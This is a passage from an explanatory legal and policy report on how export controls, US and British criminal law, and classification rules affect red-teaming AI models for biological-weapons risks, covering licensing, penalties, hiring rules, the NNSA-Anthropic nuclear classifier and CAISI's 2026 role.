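The main reason is probably that the exemptions exist to help allies build and maintain weapons together, and no ally has a lawful biological weapons programme to supply. In the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States also promised not to transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any state make them, including allies. This is a good reason not to let companies trade weaponised agents freely with Britain, but a weaker reason to require a licence before a British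 scientist reads a transcript to help stop a model from describing such agents, since the convention doesn't prohibit defensive work.

### Five colleagues and two documents

Suppose a US developer wants to show two documents to five of its staff in San Francisco. The first is an unpublished answer key on producing a listed virus, and part of the key falls under EAR entry 1E001. The second is a report that contains ITAR technical data on the military modification of an agent. One of the five is a US citizen, one holds a green card, and the others are a Canadian, a British citizen born in Iran, and a Brazilian on a work visa. The Canadian and the Brazilian have never had another citizenship or permanent residence elsewhere.

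For the EAR document, the lawyer looks up each person's country in the chart under CB Column 2, the column that applies to the virus. In the March 2026 edition, BIS marks that column for Brazil but not for Britain or Canada. BIS's *Country Groups* lists Canada, but not Brazil, as a member of the Australia Group.

| Colleague | EAR: whose country counts | EAR document | ITAR: whose country counts | ITAR document |
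|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Not applicable: US person | No licence | Not applicable: US person | No licence |
| Green-card holder | Not applicable: US person | No licence | Not applicable: US person | No licence |
| Canadian | Canada | No licence | Canada | DDTC permission needed |
| British citizen born in Iran | Britain, if that is her latest citizenship or permanent residency | No licence | Britain, and also Iran if she has ever been an Iranian citizen | DDTC permission needed; likely refusal if Iran counts |
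| Brazilian on a work visa | Brazil | BIS licence needed | Brazil | DDTC permission needed |

The two nationality rules can lead to very different results for the British citizen. If she was born an Iranian citizen and became British as an adult, she can read the EAR document without waiting for a licence. Under the ITAR, showing her the report would be an export to Iran as well as to Britain. Iran is on a list of countries for which DDTC's policy is to deny licences, and anyone who knows of a proposed transfer of technical data to a listed country must tell DDTC. A manager who offers her the report may therefore have to tell DDTC even if she never opens it. If she gets a green card, she becomes a US person and the developer can show her both documents.

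If the EAR document concerned ricin instead of a virus, the Canadian and the British citizen would also need licences, as the Brazilian already does. Nobody would need a licence if the document contained only published information.

"No licence" in the table means that the country chart doesn't require one. BIS also keeps lists of restricted people and organisations, and prohibits exports for certain uses, so the developer still has to check those lists for its Canadian and British colleagues and the organisations they work for.

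### How long permission takes

BIS's regulations give the government 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President. That limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for further information from the applicant or making certain checks abroad, so a decision can lawfully take longer. Applications took an average of 38 days in fiscal year 2023, and BIS denied about 2% of them, according to BIS figures that Reuters reported in August 2025. Reuters also reported that thousands of applications had since stalled because of turmoil at the agency, so waits may now be longer.

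A 2008 presidential directive required the State Department to decide ITAR licence applications within 60 days, with exceptions for cases such as those Congress must review. This limit is consistent with Bloomfield and colleagues' estimate of a month or more.

The averages are only a rough guide to AI testing because they include applications to ship machine tools or aircraft parts, which officials have handled for decades. Officials are less familiar with an application to show a Brazilian biologist whatever a new model might write about a virus. They might approve it quickly because its purpose is defensive, or slowly because they don't know how to describe the technology. The official figures don't list such cases separately.

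Preparing an application takes additional time, because a lawyer has to classify the documents and, for an ITAR application, the company may have to register first. A developer that expects to need foreign specialists would do better to apply for a multi-year licence, with a broad description of the information involved, before it has a model to test.

### Penalties

The government can impose a civil penalty for an export violation without showing that the company knew it was breaking the law, a standard called *strict liability*. A federal appeals court upheld this standard for the Commerce Department's rules in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), and DDTC treats civil violations of the ITAR in much the same way. A developer that honestly misclassified a transcript, or forgot to ask whether a contractor's grader was foreign, could be liable.

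In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $374,000 under the EAR and about $1.27 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. Each release can be a separate violation. If a company showed ten controlled transcripts to two foreign graders without the necessary EAR licences, the government could in principle count 20 violations, with a combined maximum penalty of about $7.5 million.

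Actual penalties for honest mistakes are usually far lower. Both agencies treat voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, and BIS has closed most such disclosures with a warning letter or no action. Large developers may worry more about losing export privileges, which either agency can suspend in serious cases. A company that sells AI services around the world could lose much more from a suspension than from a fine.

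Criminal penalties under either regime are up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, but prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The best-known deemed-export prosecution involved J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor who had worked on a US Air Force project to develop drone technology. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to ITAR technical data from the project, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. In 2011, an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

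Roth's case shows that the government will prosecute somebody for sharing information with his own students on an American campus. But Roth had ignored warnings from his university's export-control officer, so his case isn't much like that of a safety researcher who makes an uncertain judgement about a transcript in good faith. A researcher who shares a file after the company's lawyer has told her not to would be in a much worse position than one who got the classification wrong.

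### Deciding who may open which files

A *technology control plan* sets out in writing who may open which controlled files. It typically also explains how to store and label the files, how to run meetings about them, and what to do after a mistake. BIS and DDTC often want to see one when a company applies to share information with foreign staff. A foreign company that relies on the EAR's screening route must have a technology security or clearance plan, among other conditions.

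Under a plan for the five-person office, the company might keep the controlled passages of the answer key in an encrypted folder that the Brazilian could not open until her licence arrived. The other four would have access, and all five could work from a version of the key without those passages. Only the US citizen and the green-card holder would have access to the ITAR report. The company would log who opened each file, because once an investigation begins it may be hard to prove that somebody with access never looked.

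Conversations with a model are harder to handle than documents, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write. If a red-teamer shares her screen with a foreign colleague during a live test, the colleague could read controlled information before anybody can classify it. One solution is for US persons to run the riskiest sessions and have a reviewer sort the transcripts before anybody else sees them. That takes time, and it stops foreign experts from asking follow-up questions while the model is running, when their knowledge is often most useful. A developer can limit these drawbacks by reserving this procedure for tests that are likely to produce controlled information.

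Meetings need similar rules. The Canadian can take part in a discussion of the virus answer key, but if somebody brings up the military report, she has to leave or the others have to change the subject.

### Why "US citizens only" is the wrong rule

Export law doesn't require developers to hire only US citizens for sensitive testing, and another federal law generally prohibits them from doing so, even to avoid needing a licence.

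The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, asylees and most green-card holders when hiring, recruiting or dismissing. Some green-card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship soon after they become eligible. BIS's FAQs cite the same section of the Act to define the refugees and asylees who fall outside the deemed-export rule. Because export law already lets these protected groups read controlled information, an employer generally can't use export law as a reason to reject them. An employer can lawfully require citizenship when another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, as with many jobs that need a security clearance.

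The Justice Department has enforced the ban on citizenship discrimination against an employer doing work quite similar to transcript grading. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it restricted a document-review project involving ITAR data to US citizens without a second citizenship. The firm had misunderstood the ITAR, which treats US citizens as US persons even if they hold another citizenship. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying by wrongly claiming that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

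A "US persons only" rule is much safer for a job that really requires controlled information. People on temporary work visas don't have the Act's protection against citizenship-status discrimination, so the developer can usually decline to seek a licence for the Canadian or the Brazilian. But it can't reject people because of where they were born. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits national-origin discrimination, and under export law a green-card holder born in Iran has the same right to read the documents as one born in Canada.

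The ITAR nationality rule is awkward to apply because a developer has to ask foreign staff about citizenships they may have given up decades ago. Justice Department guidance from 2023 recommends keeping export-control questions separate from checks on whether a new employee may work in the United States. General Motors paid $365,000 in a settlement that year after it combined the two and demanded foreign passports from green-card holders, who didn't need to show them. A developer could instead ask everyone who will handle controlled files whether they are a US person, and ask for citizenship history only from those who answer no.

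## Can a tester break the law by asking a model about biological weapons?

A tester very probably commits no crime in the United States by asking a model about biological weapons if she does so to make it safer and keeps the answers from people who might misuse them. Unlike the deemed-export rules, the relevant laws could apply even to an American who shows her results to nobody, but most apply only if the case involves an actual biological agent or the tester knows of someone's real plan to do harm. Two laws deserve more thought, a loosely worded Commerce Department ban on assisting work on weapons and a British offence of possessing information useful to terrorists.

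### The ban on helping weapons work

Section 744.4 of the EAR requires a licence to export anything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary EAR99 item, if the exporter knows that somebody will use it to develop or produce biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that an exporter can't get around the requirement by avoiding the facts. A developer can normally send a harmless marking scheme to a Canadian grader without a licence, but not if it learns that she wants it for a biological weapon.

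Section 744.6 restricts activities even if nobody exports anything. The ban in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* applies to any US person who, without a licence, "supports" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes performing a service "you know may assist or benefit" such work. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS denies a licence if the support would make a material contribution to the weapon.

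CSET notes that, for this ban, "US person" includes anyone in the United States. A Canadian red-teamer in San Francisco is therefore a US person when she questions the model, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her a controlled file. Using only public information doesn't exempt her, because the ban concerns the help she gives, whatever information she uses.

The ban's earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), was narrower, covering services that a US person "knows will directly assist" in making or using such weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the word "directly" in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), citing a 2018 law that let it control activities that "may support" weapons work. It is easier to argue that a detailed transcript of a chatbot test "may" assist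 a weapons programme than that the testing directly assists one.

Good-faith testing probably still falls outside the ban. An ordinary evaluation involves no weapons project for the tester to assist, and an imaginary attacker in a test scenario doesn't create one. To violate the ban, the tester must also know that her work may help such a project. If the possibility of a leak were enough, the ban would cover a good deal of virology teaching and vaccine research. Bloomfield and colleagues reach the same conclusion because they consider testing an AI system fundamentally different from developing a weapon. The government also wants to see advanced models before release, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary review framework the government set up for this in June 2026. It would be odd for officials to ask for such reviews while treating the same kind of work by a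 developer as support for weapons.

The weakest point in this argument is the word "design". If a model writes a workable plan at a tester's request, a prosecutor could say that she helped to design a weapon, even though nobody meant to build it. The better answer is that a plan written to test the model, and then stored securely, brings nobody closer to a weapon. But BIS hasn't endorsed that answer. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that explicit guidance was missing, and asked BIS to confirm that good-faith evaluations need no licence under this ban.

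Export controls may apply even to a test that happens entirely within the United States and involves no foreign person, such as one run by an all-American team in California. CSET lists such activities among those the controls don't reach. However, Bloomfield and colleagues read the ban as also covering help to weapons work inside the country, and the phrase "any country or destination worldwide" fits their reading better. A developer would be unwise to rely on CSET's reading.

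Civil liability under the EAR is usually strict, but the violation here requires knowledge that the service may assist work on weapons. This gives testers some protection even from fines. A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness.

### What the federal crimes require

A tester who complies with the EAR, even one with a BIS licence, still has to comply with the criminal statutes. The main ones are the biological weapons offence (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013), the weapons-instruction offence (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), and two offences of material support for terrorism.

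| Offence | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: section 175(a) | Making, acquiring or keeping an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or any organisation to do so | Acts knowingly, for a purpose that isn't peaceful | Life |
| Unjustified possession: section 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knows that she has it | 10 years |
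| Weapons instruction: section 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intends its use in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends this | 20 years |
| Support for a terrorist crime: section 2339A | Providing money, training, expert advice or other help | Knows or intends that it will help somebody prepare or commit a listed crime, such as a section 175 offence | 15 years, or life if somebody dies |
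| Support for a terrorist group: section 2339B | Providing such help to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist | Knows that the group is designated or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if somebody dies |

Section 175 concerns physical things. The definition of a biological agent, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), covers microorganisms, infectious substances and their components, so a transcript doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is. A tester who elicits, stores or circulates a transcript could still commit the offence by knowingly helping an organisation to make a weapon, or by conspiring with someone who wants one, but sharing the transcript with a colleague who wants to grade it doesn't fit either description.

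The exception for peaceful purposes matters more if testing moves into a laboratory. The U.S. Code excludes "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes" from the meaning of "for use as a weapon". Checking whether a model's advice works is research with a protective aim. But under section 175(b) the government doesn't have to prove that anybody wanted a weapon, only that the type or quantity of material lacked a reasonable peaceful justification. A tester who grew a dangerous agent might have to explain why a harmless one wouldn't have been enough. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how evaluators already ask models to engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins, which largely avoids the problem.

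**Section 842(p)** covers information, so it looks more threatening. Asking a model a question and saving the answer are not, on their own, teaching or distributing. Emailing a harmful answer to a grader probably is "distribution", and the ban extends to information that pertains only "in part" to making a weapon. A tester who sends the answer on is protected because she doesn't intend a violent crime and doesn't know of a recipient who does. A red-teamer who tells a model that she wants to attack a city is playing a role, and her false statement doesn't give her that intent.

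After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Senate approved an earlier version of this law that would have punished anyone who teaches bomb-making and "intends or knows" that somebody will use the information for a crime. Senators heard that explosives manufacturers teach such things legitimately, and commentators doubted that the proposal was compatible with free speech. The law that Congress passed in 1999 ties knowledge to a particular recipient. A researcher who publishes a harmful answer may know that some stranger could misuse it without knowing that a specific person intends to. Publication could still be reckless, and she might find it harder to defend herself under section 744.6 once the text is public.

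**Material support** is the one area where a good purpose may not protect a tester. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld section 2339B even as applied to people who wanted to teach designated groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. A tester who knowingly trained such a group couldn't defend herself by saying she was studying how its members use AI. Ordinary evaluation is far from this situation, but the rule is a reason to find out who the participants in an uplift trial are. A tester who gives a transcript to her employer's safety team isn't supporting a terrorist group or a terrorist crime.

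If a tester discovers that a colleague or participant has a real plan and keeps sending that person answers, she could then have the knowledge that all these offences require and that she lacked before. Courts can also treat deliberate blindness to such a plan as knowledge.

### Britain's possession offence

A tester is more likely to have to justify her work under British law. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist. Prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* made clear that downloading counts as collecting, and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years.

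A model's usable answer about a biological attack could easily be information of this kind. The tester may commit the basic offence when she saves it, and each British colleague who receives a copy also possesses it. Their defence is *reasonable excuse*. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise it, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Since 2019 the Act has expressly counted academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. A virologist who grades transcripts as part of a university study is doing academic research, but a developer's employee or a freelance red-teamer may be doing neither. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and testing a model to prevent attacks is a very strong excuse. A British court would very probably accept it from a tester who had a contract, a test plan and secure storage.

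An excuse can be true and harmless without being reasonable in law. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that a prisoner who said he had collected terrorist material to annoy prison staff had no reasonable excuse. Somebody who collects alarming answers from curiosity, or to win an argument online, might also lack one. *(Un)reasonable excuses*, a law journal article, criticises the offence as notoriously broad and vague and the defence as too narrow to balance it. It proposes a broadly interpreted defence of "lawful object" instead, which would suit testers better because it would depend on the type of activity.

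### Has anyone been charged?

No government is widely known to have charged or publicly warned a good-faith evaluator for asking a model about biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues don't mention such a case, though they would have had good reason to cite one. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than a court ruling or a statement from BIS would be, because officials can warn people privately and such tests are only a few years old.

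Researchers have also done this work openly, which suggests they did not fear arrest. Walsh (2024) describes a RAND Corporation study in which 15 groups of three people played attackers and planned biological misuse, some using chatbots. Cohen reports in *Smart Enough to Know Better* that a team at the University of Southern California tested whether a chatbot's advice would violate biological weapons law. The Law Reform Institute publicised its own attempts to get controlled military information from models.

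The closest thing to an official warning went to a developer and concerned access to models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that in June 2026 BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign persons access to two models, then lifted the requirement within three weeks. BIS can send US persons a similar notice about activities that "could involve" support for weapons. It doesn't appear to have sent one to a tester, but the ban applies even to people who haven't received a notice.

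The risk of conviction therefore seems very low for an evaluator who works for a developer and handles the answers carefully. She or her employer is more likely to be too cautious. A lawyer who approves a test gets little credit if it goes well, and may have to explain their reading of "may assist or benefit" to a prosecutor if it goes badly. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that researchers will hold back for fear of prison. That is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and don't identify any test cancelled because of the activity ban.

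A developer can reduce both risks by writing down the purpose of a test before it starts, limiting who can open the answers, and telling staff whom to contact if a participant's questions seem to serve another purpose. The written record would help show the tester's intent, which most of the offences depend on. These steps don't replace a licence if the transcript contains controlled information and a foreign colleague needs to read it.

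### Testers without a developer's permission

An independent researcher who tests a public model from home has the same legal defences as other testers but less evidence to support them. She may have no contract, supervisor or approved protocol, and the developer may be unable to tell her questions from an attacker's. In Britain she may also find it harder to show that she was doing academic research.

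*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that AI developers' usage policies generally prohibit attempts to elicit harmful answers, including some that are legal, and that breaking the policy breaks the terms of service. The developer can then close a tester's account or, in principle, sue her. Computer-misuse law is a smaller risk if she uses an ordinary account, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that misusing access one already has isn't a federal hacking offence. The risk grows if she gets around a technical barrier, such as a ban on her account.

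## What can governments tell AI developers about biological threats?

Most of the engineers who build an AI model's filters have no security clearance, so US officials can't share classified knowledge about biological weapons with them. An official may know that an answer is dangerous but be unable to explain why to the person who has to block it. Governments and developers work around this by getting security clearances for a few staff, letting officials run tests themselves, or using classified knowledge to write unclassified warning signs. They have publicly described using such warning signs for nuclear weapons, but not for biological ones.

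### What officials may classify

Most US secrecy rules come from Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. The officials who may classify new information are mainly agency heads and the subordinates they choose. They may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if it falls into one of eight subject categories, which include the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. They must also be able to describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. The level of secrecy rises with the expected damage, from Confidential to Secret (serious damage) to Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage).

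Health officials can classify information too. In December 2001, after that autumn's anthrax letters, President Bush gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services authority to classify information up to the Secret level. But no official may classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security.

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the facts together reveal something that meets the same standard. Suppose an intelligence analyst lists ten published papers that scientists in a foreign weapons programme have been studying. Anybody can read the papers, but the list shows what the programme is working on and how much the United States knows about it. This rule doesn't apply to an answer key that a developer compiles from published papers for its own use, because the government doesn't own or control the key and didn't commission it.

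### Who may see classified information

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a *need to know*, meaning that she requires that particular information for an authorised government purpose. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance can't read an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory just because it interests her.

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. Agencies can give a non-citizen limited access, up to Secret, if she has rare expertise that they can't find in a citizen, but they seldom do. Secrecy rules are therefore stricter than export controls for some of a developer's staff. A green-card holder can read any export-controlled transcript without a licence, but she normally can't attend a classified briefing about it.

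A company also needs a *facility clearance* before it can do classified work. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific need, and the government then examines its foreign ownership and clears its senior managers. To keep classified files on its own premises, the company also needs approved storage and computers. A developer with large foreign investors may have to exclude them from its classified work.

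In an emergency, an agency head can authorise the disclosure of classified information to uncleared people to respond to an imminent threat to life. Officials could use this power to warn a developer about a plot in progress, but it wouldn't cover months of routine testing.

### Why nuclear secrets are different

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is automatically secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The Energy Department applies the rule even to data that private people work out without access to secrets, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

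It is unclear whether the rule would survive a free-speech challenge. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had no access to classified files. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

Congress has passed no such law for biology. Since 1985, presidential policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security requires control. In 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board wanted some details left out of two papers on bird flu. US health officials had helped to fund the research, but the board could only recommend the omissions to the scientists and journals. In 2012 it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing them.

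US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created. It makes some sense that biology has no such rule. Governments produced most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons design in closed laboratories, and few people outside them need it. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon comes from medicine and agriculture, so a born-secret rule for biology could make a hospital virologist's notes classified.

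### What a company finds out by itself

Officials generally can't classify a biological finding that a developer makes with its own money, however dangerous it is, because it isn't the government's information. This holds even if the company's biologists discover that a model can solve a problem that held back an old weapons programme. Export controls and the criminal statutes still apply. A finding about nuclear weapons design, by contrast, would be secret as soon as someone wrote it down, even if the company had funded the work.

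The main exception for private work is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government keep a patent application secret. It has little relevance to test results because companies don't usually try to patent them.

If a company works under a government contract, officials can classify its findings because they are information produced for the government. A classified contract normally comes with instructions on what is secret and at what level, and the company's cleared staff mark their documents accordingly. A developer that wants to publish its results or show them to a foreign colleague should settle whether it can do so before it signs the contract.

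What cleared staff learn can also make a company's own work classified. Under the Defense Department's rules for cleared contractors, officials can classify a contractor's independent finding if it incorporates classified information the contractor has already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. If a cleared biologist puts a fact from a secret briefing into a test question, the question is classified and her uncleared colleagues can't run it. A careful developer might therefore keep the people who write its ordinary test questions out of such briefings.

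If a developer voluntarily sends its findings to CAISI, officials may classify any analysis they write using secret information, but the developer's original report probably stays unclassified.

### Restricted but unclassified records

*Controlled unclassified information* is information held by or for a government agency that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits the agency to protect. A recipient needs a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. Agencies can also bar foreign nationals from seeing some of it, so an official could give a restricted document to an uncleared American engineer but not to a Canadian colleague. The category doesn't cover a developer's own test results unless they came from the government or the developer produced them for it.

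The government also protects records about *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that laboratories may generally possess only after registering with federal health or agriculture officials. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 63 of them. Under a 2002 law, agencies responding to public requests withhold records that show which laboratory holds which agent and how it guards them. These records would be more useful for stealing an agent than for testing a model. The protection doesn't cover the general science of the agents, so it rarely stops an official from explaining why one of them is dangerous. A developer that tests a model and keeps no agents doesn't have to register.

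### Knowing the answer without the reason

An intelligence agency may know that one technical problem delayed a foreign weapons programme for years. A model that solves this problem would be more dangerous than one that gives a long and accurate account of everything else, but a grader who hasn't heard of the programme might give both models' answers the same score. An official who knows about the problem can't correct the grader, because saying which answer is more dangerous would reveal the secret.

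Filters can also reveal secrets. If a filter blocks one method but allows three similar ones, anyone who probes it can guess which method worries the government. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer broad rules, while developers want narrower ones.

Staff with security clearances are the most direct solution. They can attend briefings and then, within limits the agency approves, change what the company works on. For example, they might ask for more tests on one family of biological agents without explaining why. Their colleagues have to take the request on trust, which gets harder when a filter blocks paying customers and engineers want to relax it.

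Officials can also question the model themselves. Secret questions can't pass through a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on computers the government has approved for classified work. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that the government has too few advanced chips in its classified systems, and proposed that private investors help build more. OpenAI could profit from such a project, but a shortage would limit how many large models officials can test this way. The developer may also learn only that its model failed in some category. Without the questions, it can't check the grading or be sure it has fixed the right weakness.

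The third method is to share only the part of the secret that outsiders need. Intelligence agencies do this with *tearline* reports, whose shareable portion omits sensitive sources and details. For an AI model, officials can list the topics and technical details that suggest somebody is working on a weapon. The list must be general enough to be unclassified but specific enough to distinguish a weapon-maker from a student.

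### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented example of this third method concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret computing environment in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones.

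NNSA's experts couldn't show Anthropic's engineers classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations. After about a year of testing, the experts wrote a list of indicators that separate weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine and policy. The government restricts the list but hasn't classified it, so engineers without clearances can use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial conversations, so it didn't have to share real ones.

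Anthropic reported that the classifier sorted about 96% of the test conversations correctly, catching about 95% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones. The test was small, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. If the test contained 100 harmless conversations, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 mistaken flags for every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

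Anthropic then used the classifier on some real conversations, and it raised false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises groups of related conversations, helped reviewers recognise that the flagged conversations were harmless. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

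Outsiders can't check much of this because they can't see the indicators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also pointed out to Wired in 2025 that a model may do well in NNSA's tests simply because nobody trained it on sensitive nuclear data. In that case, a good result wouldn't show that the tests were thorough. Her objection applies more to the government's model tests than to the classifier, which checks users' questions whether or not the model can answer them.

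The case shows that officials can pass on useful conclusions from secret knowledge without giving the whole engineering team security clearances. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But such a partnership depends on good relations between the company and the government. In 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on how its models could be used, as HSF Kramer describes.

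### Is there a biological equivalent?

No government or developer seems to have publicly described a biological classifier built from indicators that officials derived from secret knowledge. Developers filter biological conversations, but say they built the filters with their own staff and outside scientists. Government testers have tried to defeat some of these filters, and may have privately advised developers on what to block.

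The previous administration planned at least the testing. A national security memorandum of October 2024 put NNSA in charge of classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks. For chemical and biological threats, it required several agencies to prepare a roadmap for classified evaluations and the Energy Department to start a pilot project. No results from either appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the work stopped or continued in secret.

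The closest public project, DualChem, concerns chemistry. Scale AI worked with CAISI on this set of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and Scale keeps them private. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. DualChem shows that CAISI can develop a restricted test with a private company, but FedScoop's account does not suggest that secret knowledge went into the questions.

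A biological version of the nuclear classifier would be harder to build. Few people outside government have a good reason to ask for details of a nuclear weapon's design, so a filter can be strict about such requests, but a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question about a virus. NNSA was also an obvious partner for the nuclear work, whereas the government's knowledge of biological threats is spread across health, defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

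Despite these difficulties, officials could begin with a list of indicators drawn from past state weapons programmes, where the overlap with medicine is probably smaller. If the list were too revealing to publish, they could give it to developers as controlled unclassified information.

### CAISI and its partners

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements didn't include some leading developers or provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

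Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the agreements are voluntary and cover unclassified evaluations. Classified information has to come from other agencies. CAISI's main link to them is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A member with a security clearance could steer an unclassified test towards the right subject without saying why. CSIS recommends that CAISI test biological design tools (AI models that work with genetic sequences or proteins) with the taskforce's help. Little is publicly known about what the taskforce has done.

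Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants CAISI to focus on risks that could lead to a pandemic. She argues that dozens of tests for lesser dangers would be hard to pay for, and that leading companies already run many of them. CAISI's budget supports her argument. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

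### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow down releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

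The order doesn't mention biology. A model that was mediocre at hacking but outstanding at virology wouldn't meet the order's definition, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. Even for hacking, developers could still receive unexplained results, because officials may share their assessments "as appropriate" but the test itself is secret.

The order also rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence. HSF Kramer still question how voluntary the review is, because officials imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models ten days later.

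The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it didn't publish the document or the measures testers would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published either by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't tell whether officials added biological tests to the framework.

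Later measures do mention biology. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal controls on biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account describes any plan to give auditors or companies classified information about threats.

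In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter covers biosecurity, and that it will consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would help officials learn about misuse, but it wouldn't require them to tell developers anything.

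CAISI has become less independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials told AP that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. AP also found that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still publishes guidance, and in October it helped produce ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

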